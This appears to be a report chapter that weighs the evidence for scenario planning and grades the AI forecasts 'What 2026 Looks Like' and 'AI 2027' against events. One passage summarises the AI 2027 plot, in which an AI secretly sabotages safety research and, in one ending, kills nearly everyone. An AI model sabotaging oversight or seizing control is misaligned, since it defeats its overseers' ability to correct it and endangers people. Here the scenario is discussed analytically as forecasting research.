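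The US Coast Guard has used scenarios for longer than most public bodies. It started in the late 1990s with Project Long View, and since 2003 it has repeated the exercise about every four years under the name Evergreen. Officers imagine the service working in several very different futures, then look for strategies that would help in most of them. J. Peter Scoblic, who has written with Tetlock about combining scenarios with forecasts, described the programme in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2020.

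One strategy from Long View was to learn much more about which vessels were near American shores and what they were carrying. The Coast Guard had already worked out this idea when the attacks of September 2001 made it urgent. Scoblic argues that the exercise prepared officers to act on it. He doesn't claim that the service predicted the attacks, though one Long View scenario did include frequent terrorism.

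Tracking ships is a good example of a robust plan, because it also helps against smugglers and in rescues. The case is weaker evidence that the scenarios caused the improvement, since Congress would probably have paid for better coastal surveillance after the attacks whatever the Coast Guard had written in 1999. Scoblic also relied heavily on officers who had taken part, and they had a motive to think their time was well spent.

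He thinks repetition matters because officers change jobs every few years, so hardly anyone in the service would remember a single exercise for long. Repeating it also lets people who first took part as junior officers bring the habit to senior posts. The argument is sensible, but the Coast Guard can't show what would have happened if it had stopped after Long View.

### Do companies that use foresight earn more?

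Researchers can avoid selecting only famous cases by comparing many companies. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared companies in two British industries, water supply and information technology consulting. The European Environment Agency reports that companies using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. The agency's reviewers could find no other study of scenarios and company performance. Britain has only a few dozen water companies, so the result for that industry must rest on a small sample, and Phelps and colleagues described their work as exploratory.

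Rohrbeck and Kum published a more ambitious study in 2018. In 2008 they had assessed roughly 80 large companies, mostly European, on how uncertain their business environment was and how well developed their foresight was. They defined foresight as all the ways a company looks for and responds to change, of which scenarios are only one. They counted a company as prepared if it had about as much foresight as its environment required. By 2015 the prepared companies were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as fast.

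The seven-year gap strengthens the study, because high profits in 2015 can't have paid for the foresight that the researchers measured in 2008. But good management alone could explain the result, since a company with capable managers in 2008 probably did many things well, including foresight, and probably still had capable managers in 2015.

Suppose there are 100 companies, half of them well run and half badly run. The well-run ones earn a return of 12 per cent and the badly run ones 6 per cent, and scenarios make no difference to either. But well-run companies are more likely to use them:

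| | Use scenarios | Don't use scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies (12% return) | 40 | 10 |
| Badly run companies (6% return) | 10 | 40 |
| Average return | 10.8% | 7.2% |

Companies that use scenarios could earn 50% more than others even if the scenarios had no effect. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare companies that were equally well run to begin with, or follow companies as they start and stop using scenarios. With the second method, they would still have to separate the effects of stopping from those of financial trouble, since a firm might stop because it is in trouble and cutting costs.

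Surveys of managers are easier to carry out but less informative. Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz surveyed 77 large companies and concluded that formal foresight helps companies notice change, respond to it, learn, and influence others. Wilkinson and Kupers cite the survey as part of the growing evidence that foresight works, but the people who answer such surveys often run the foresight programme or have paid for it. Popularity is no better a guide to whether foresight works. Wilkinson and Kupers also report that 65 per cent of companies in a survey by the consultancy Bain expected to use scenario planning in 2011, which shows that managers like it or think they ought to do it.

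### Scenarios in public policy

The European Environment Agency's 2009 review concentrated on government. After reading 52 works, its reviewers found little compelling evidence for the large claims people make about scenarios. The few studies of effects were mostly favourable, but the effects were often modest. Climate scenarios, for example, were mainly used for further modelling, although they also helped to frame public debate. A group that looked at foresight more broadly concluded that it had limited relevance to practical policy decisions.

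Governments have to write scenarios for a more varied audience than Shell did. A company's planners can find out what worries a handful of directors and write for them, but an environmental scenario concerns several ministries, regional authorities, industries and campaigners, who want different things and may have no decision in common. The review describes a project at a Dutch spatial research institute whose participants had three contradictory ideas of what the axes of their scenario grid meant. They never agreed, and they published several reports that treated the axes differently.

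Public scenarios also tend to leave out surprises, although surprises are a major reason for writing them. A US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies in 1999 and found that all of them mainly projected the concerns of the time into the future. In another comparison, only 11 of 22 studies included a sudden break with the past, and none of those 11 had built its scenarios with a computer model.

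The reviewers, who included Robert Lempert, a co-inventor of robust decision making, favoured using scenarios to find robust plans as a remedy. They acknowledged that they had found no study that later checked whether organisations using this kind of analysis had done better. The review is now old, but in 2020 Frith and Tapinos found much the same shortage of evidence about scenario planning.

### Climate scenarios on demand

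Governments have started to make companies write scenarios. Australian law now requires large companies to report how they would fare in at least two climate futures, one with warming held to 1.5 degrees and one with warming well above 2 degrees. The requirement is meant to help directors discover risks while preparing the report and to let investors compare companies.

Wade and others studied 24 major Australian companies in six industries exposed to climate change, according to a summary by Chermack and colleagues. Many of the companies treated their climate scenarios as a disclosure exercise. Most said little about how they had built the scenarios, what they had assumed or how the results had affected their strategy. Only some could point to a definite change in their investments, business or risk management. The companies also used such different temperatures and data sources that investors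 could hardly compare them, and a company could choose a future in which it looked good.

The researchers worked from public reports, so they may have missed some real decisions. A mining company that has quietly decided to sell its coal mines, for example, has good reason not to announce it in a climate report. But companies can also exaggerate in their reports, so their true record could be better or worse than the reports suggest.

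Requiring a scenario evidently gets companies to produce a document, but it doesn't make them use it to test a decision. Some companies leave much of the work to consultants, who take what they have learned with them when they go. The retailer could easily do the same by paying someone to write its strike story, printing it in the annual report and selling the second warehouse in the spring as planned, without testing that plan against the story.

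### Conditions that recur

The scenarios that changed something usually served a decision that somebody was about to make. Shell's first set had no effect because it concerned the future of oil in general, while "Hard Times" concerned whether to expand the refineries. Of the conditions the cases share, this one has the widest support, since the Australian reports and the confusion in the Dutch project also suggest that scenarios without a decision achieve little. But nobody has compared similar exercises with and without a decision. Having one also isn't enough, because the exercise in Hodgkinson and Wright's case failed even though the managers urgently needed to decide.

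For scenarios to be useful, the people who will make the decisions usually have to take part in producing them. Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988 after a decade of neglect, began interviewing the company's leaders about their worries before writing anything. His successor did more than a hundred interviews of three or four hours each. Wilkinson and Kupers say that leaders have rarely dismissed the scenarios since. The European Environment Agency also reports that much of the benefit comes from taking part rather than from reading the result. This evidence is again mostly testimony, and participation carries a risk, because when the NASA centre's leaders took over the writing, they produced futures that kept their old assumptions.

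So somebody also has to challenge those assumptions. Wack did this well with his three miracles, which let managers see for themselves how much luck their existing plans required. The managers in Hodgkinson and Wright's case seem to have found the challenge unbearable. If Hodgkinson and Wright's explanation is right, planners should present at least one workable response with each serious threat. Janis and Mann's theory makes this a reasonable guess, but researchers could easily test it by giving some management teams only the threat and others the threat with a possible response.

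Repeating the exercise has the weakest support. The Coast Guard and Shell have repeated theirs for decades, but organisations tend to repeat what they already like, so a long-running programme may be a result of success rather than a cause of it. Shell now writes new scenarios when it needs them instead of on a fixed timetable, partly because people grow attached to familiar stories. An organisation that repeats the exercise could at least learn whether it works. Before each round, it could write down which decisions are still open and what it would choose today. At the next round, it could check which choices had changed and whether it was glad of the changes.

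## AI scenarios checked against events

Outsiders can rarely check a company's scenarios, because few companies publish them with dates. AI scenarios are often published with dates, and two are now old enough to check against events. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* came out in August 2021, and its final year is nearly over. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with four others, came out in April 2025.

### How to grade a story

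A grader first lists every statement in the scenario that could prove false. For each one, she writes a rule for deciding whether it came true and assigns a weight based on how much else in the scenario depends on it. Vague statements need the most work. For example, Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" before putting the prediction's probability at about 6 per cent.

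The grader also records what a simple rule would have predicted on the day the scenario appeared, such as no change or the same growth as the year before, because a scenario can be mostly right and still be no more accurate than the rule.

The table applies this to five claims that *AI 2027* made about 2025, using "nothing changes" as the simple rule. Most of the outcomes come from AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

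| Claim | Right if | What happened | *AI 2027* | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Within 5 points | 74.5% | Wrong | Right |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of the year | Within a fifth | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Right | Wrong |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | Within a fifth | OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and $500 billion in October | Wrong | Right |
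| Coding agents make large changes to programs on their own | Such an agent sells widely | Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September | Right | Wrong |
| No chatbot misbehaves as badly as some did in 2023–24, unless users prompt it | No such incident all year | Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts | Unclear | Unclear |

If a right answer earns one point and an unclear one earns half, the story and the simple rule both score 2.5 out of 5. But most of the later plot depends on coding agents, so a grader might reasonably count the claim about them four times. The story then scores 5.5 out of 8, and the simple rule still scores 2.5.

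The result depends as much on the choice of simple rule. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in 2024, from about $2 billion to $6 billion, and anyone who expected it to triple again would also have forecast $18 billion. With that rule for revenue and equal weights, the simple forecaster scores 3.5 and beats the story.

A grader who already knows the results can therefore reach almost any verdict, so she should fix the rules and weights beforehand. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another well-known AI forecast, at least states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. Authors can also help by attaching probabilities to specific tasks. For each of five areas, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists one task that it estimates AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20 per cent chance.

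Claims can also stand or fall together. If coding agents had failed, revenue would probably have been lower too, so two hits there are worth less than two unrelated ones. When every pair among *n* claims has a correlation of *r*, the claims carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 35 claims and a correlation of 0.3, that is 35/11.2, or about three.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

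*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions in the story's first three years and graded them like this:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns are each too low by one.) The share of correct claims fell from 78 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the third. A decline is to be expected, since each year of the story builds on the year before.

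The grader also multiplied correctness, from 0 to 2, by difficulty, from 1 to 5. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of 10. Isaac Asimov had averaged 2.50 on the same scale, but he made his predictions an average of 36 years ahead. The grader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some grades after a conversation with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. When the grader asked a language model to list the predictions instead, it found two that the human had missed, but it also merged some, skipped others and got some years wrong.

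Kokotajlo went through the whole story himself with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. These are some of the main claims:

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue can repay training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI was earning over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Hit |
| AI improves by running for longer and in teams, more than by getting bigger | 2025 | Companies built reasoning models and agents | Hit |
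| The age of the AI assistant begins | 2026 | Kokotajlo and Collier agree that it has | Hit |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Kokotajlo says billions do | Too low |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions | 2024 | The US imposed them in 2022 | Right event, wrong year |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse | Miss |
| AI learns to act on its own by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Companies used coding, maths and web research | Miss |
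| Political groups split into separate internets | 2026 | They still share the main platforms | Miss |
| AI propaganda spreads widely | 2024 onwards | Less than he feared, but nobody has good data | Probably a miss |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | 2024 | Some companies trained bigger ones | Unclear |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists the last claim among the story's most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a mistake. The disagreement may be over the meaning of the vague word "substantially" rather than over what happened.

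The story was more accurate about technology than about society. Kokotajlo thinks he expected technology companies to keep favouring the political left, which would have driven conservatives to build their own systems. Several companies instead became more neutral or changed sides, so the plot he had based on that assumption was wrong too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists several exceptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. On the more systematic grading, a little over half of the claims were right, which is still good for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT.

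Selection explains part of its fame, as with Shell's oil scenarios, because people remember successful forecasts and forget most of the failures. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

But very few people published a year-by-year story about AI in 2021, so there weren't many to choose from. A stronger reason for caution is that many of the correct predictions depend on one assumption, that language models would keep improving quickly and people would pay for them. Some people who followed the field closely may have expected the same without writing a story. The best way to avoid selection bias is to grade the author's next forecast, because readers knew about it before anyone could tell whether it was right.

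### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *AI 2027* that they wrote the story forward to an ending, then threw it away and wrote it again.

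In the story, AI agents speed up AI research during 2026. In early 2027 China steals the leading American company's best model, and by the end of the year AI has gone from automating programming to outperforming people at everything. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design and narrowly keep control.

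The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They wrote the other ending to show what success might require, and because a single ending would have made them look too certain. They also tried to write a better ending in which people had years to make AI safe, but couldn't find believable politics for it, which Lifland counts as something they learned.

The project published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI's goals, the date of automated programming ("timelines") and the speed of progress after that ("takeoff"). The computing power forecast fed into the story, as did the list of possible goals, from which the team picked one. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland says they mainly explained the team's reasoning. A mistake in the timelines forecast therefore weakens the case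 for the story's dates, even though the dates didn't come from that forecast.

### Why the title says 2027

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when it published. Lifland's was around 2031. AGI is as likely to arrive before the median date as after it. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the most likely year.

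The two differ when a distribution is skewed, with a long tail on one side. AGI can't arrive much earlier than next year, but it could arrive decades later. An imaginary forecaster might believe this:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later or never | 44% | 100% |

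Her single most likely year for AGI is 2027, but her median is 2030 and she thinks there is a 77 per cent chance that it comes after 2027, so she will hardly have been wrong if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

When forecasts are skewed, the median gap between two events can differ from the gap between their median dates. In early 2026, Lifland's median was 2032 for automated programming and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the gap between them was only about 15 months. In the futures where the gap is long, it can be very long, which pushes back the median date for AGI.

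*AI 2027* names a single year in its title, and Lifland admits that this made readers focus on the date more than the team had expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI later moved to 2030. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took such a change as proof that the original was a fantasy. The team's forecasts had changed, but Kokotajlo's moved by about two years, from a date that was already later than 2027.

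They have since moved back towards 2027. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

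### How fast events have moved

In February 2026 the team graded its claims about 2025 by pace. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, reached $500 billion about six months after publication instead of the predicted two, a pace of roughly a third.

The overall pace was about 65 per cent, averaged across categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, and the team didn't want one subject to dominate. Averaging by category is a sensible way to handle predictions that are likely to be right or wrong together, and it also lowered the grade.

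The authors then used this pace to revise their dates. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that much progress takes 32 months, which moves the date to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that events will unfold as the scenario describes, only faster or slower. If AI progress stalls, or AI becomes excellent at programming but stays poor at choosing research topics, a single pace can't describe how reality differs from the scenario.

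The grade also depends on which prediction the team checks. METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The task length that AI could handle with 80 per cent reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path in the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. A reader who had seen only the graph would reasonably use the lower figure.

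The team judged most of its descriptive claims on track, though it noted that some were already true when it wrote them. One clear mistake was overstating the leading company's advantage. The story put rivals 3 to 9 months behind, but the team now thinks the gap was at most two months. In the story, that lead gives the managers time to slow down.

AI was also speeding up AI research by less than the story predicted. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated the speedup in early 2025, before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Part of the gap between the story and events therefore comes from a wrong estimate of the starting point.

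By July 2026 the team put the overall pace at closer to 75 per cent. Revenue has grown faster than that. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August, and Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Outside reviewers disagree about how well *AI 2027* has held up. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) says it described agents well, since they improved greatly at coding and research while consumers mostly ignored them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its staff's work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could do with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Real work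 is better evidence than a benchmark of whether AI can replace researchers, but staff may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

*AI 2027*, in the copy posted by Manuel, says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. A year of the scenario could then take from ten weeks to five years, so 65 or 75 per cent of the predicted pace is well within that range. Some smaller claims will be easier to settle within weeks, including a 30 per cent rise in the stock market during 2026 and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington.

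### The argument over the timelines model

The best-known technical criticism came from the blogger titotal in June 2025. The team's model projected METR's measure of task length forward to the point where AI could do a programmer's whole job. It gave a 45 per cent weight to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10 per cent to growth slower than exponential.

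Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less. The time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is then

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The superexponential curve predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of any length after five years, whether it starts with one-hour or one-second tasks. titotal objected that the curve depended little on AI's present ability, and that the team had little evidence for choosing it.

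Lifland accepts some of titotal's detailed criticisms, and the team changed its model in response. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had already pointed out some of the problems. Lifland still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general. He also defends the curve, arguing that it must bend upwards at some point because an AI that was better than every person at every task would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could do.

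That argument shows that the curve bends eventually, but not when. Lifland's newer model gives superexponential growth a 90 per cent weight, and progress in it depends on computing power and better algorithms instead of the date. He chose the number that sets the curve's shape partly by asking himself how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one, and gave some weight to past data. He says a significant change to this number can move the forecast a lot. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two more kinds of evidence that the team added in August 2026, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. These should make the forecast depend less on one person's intuition.

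An earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra failed in a similar way. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was about 200 per cent, and this error was enough to make the forecast wrong.

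### Forecasts of slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to reorganise their work around it, and say the last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, also expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay such changes.

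*AI 2027* argues that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like AGI appeared, and that AGI would not be normal. They disagree mainly about whether AGI is near. The record so far fits both accounts, because AI has spread quickly among programmers and slowly among shoppers.

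*AI as Normal Technology* contains too few dated claims to grade, but *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) makes several in reply to Kokotajlo's team. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving".

These claims aren't due for another year, but they already have two problems under the rules used for *AI 2027*. First, people who disagree about AI will also disagree about what counts as "scary" or "meaningful". Second, a forecast of little change is almost the same as the simple rule, so even if it is right, it can't show any skill beyond that rule. A grader could make the second claim clearer by counting AI as meaningfully self-improving if it makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, a measure taken from *AI 2027*, which expected AI to reach that level by early 2026.

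Other people did put numbers on slower change. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecast of what a continuing trend would bring. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

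On this evidence, *AI 2027* was wrong in the less common direction, but the comparison depends on the measure. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 per cent, so they overestimated progress on the benchmark, as *AI 2027* did. But they expected only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue, which *AI 2027* predicted to within about 10 per cent.

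### Officials, racing and share prices

Lifland says he would have given *AI 2027* about a one in ten chance of getting as much attention as it did. JD Vance read it, and a member of the team testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was annoyed when the team changed its dates. So officials knew about the story. Marcus also claims that American policy was built around its picture of imminent AGI, but he offers little evidence beyond similar talking points, and officials were also hearing from the heads of AI companies that AGI was imminent.

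Marcus also calls such stories "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they make the companies' products sound nearly all-powerful. A related criticism is that a story about a race with China encourages such a race, because readers may remember that China steals the model and is only months behind, and conclude that America must hurry.

*AI 2027* presents itself as a prediction, not a recommendation, and in the ending where America races ahead, AI kills everyone. That should discourage racing if readers believe the whole story. But readers who believe in the race and doubt that AI would turn on its makers will conclude that America should speed up. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of reader is more common. A researcher could find out by giving officials one ending, both endings or neither, then asking how much they would spend on speed and on safety.

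Share prices measure readers' reactions more directly. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an imagined memo from June 2028 in which AI has put many office workers out of a job and the stock market has collapsed. On the next trading day, shares in several companies it mentioned, including DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply, and many news reports blamed the memo. But investors were also worried that day about new American tariffs and unrelated AI products. The memo probably moved some prices, but the fall in the whole market is poor evidence of how much. Comparing the companies it named with similar ones it left out would give a better estimate.

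### Stories that change what happens

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it helps cause the event it describes. For example, prices will fall if enough investors sell because they have read that prices will fall. A prediction is self-defeating if it helps prevent the event it describes.

The retailer's strike story could help prevent a strike or help bring one about. Suppose the employer reads it, sees how much damage an August strike would do, and decides in May to postpone the cranes. The chance of a strike falls from 30 per cent to 10, and none happens. The analyst's forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.09, worse than the 0.01 for a forecast of 10 per cent, although her story may have prevented the strike. Suppose instead that the union's leaders read it, learn that the autumn stock will be at sea in August, and call the strike for then. The story will seem to have predicted the date, although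 the leaders chose it partly because of the story.

*AI 2027* may also have led some people to invest faster and others to call for a slowdown. In November 2026, the team forecast an intelligence explosion for 2027 and published proposals for slowing AI development. If governments or companies adopt similar measures and the explosion doesn't come, the team can say that its warning worked, while critics can say that there was never anything to prevent.

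Authors can make that dispute easier to settle by giving two probabilities for the predicted events in advance, one that assumes nobody acts on the warning and one that allows for the response they expect. They should also say what would count as acting on it, such as the leading companies halving the computing power they use for training. If nobody acts in that way and the events don't happen in 2027, the first estimate was probably too high.

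A grader can also separate the claims by how easily the scenario could affect them. *AI 2027* had little influence on a benchmark score three months after publication, so its prediction of that score is a fair test of the authors' foresight. It could have much more influence on whether the United States and China race. If they do race, that would be weaker evidence of foresight, because the scenario may have helped cause it.
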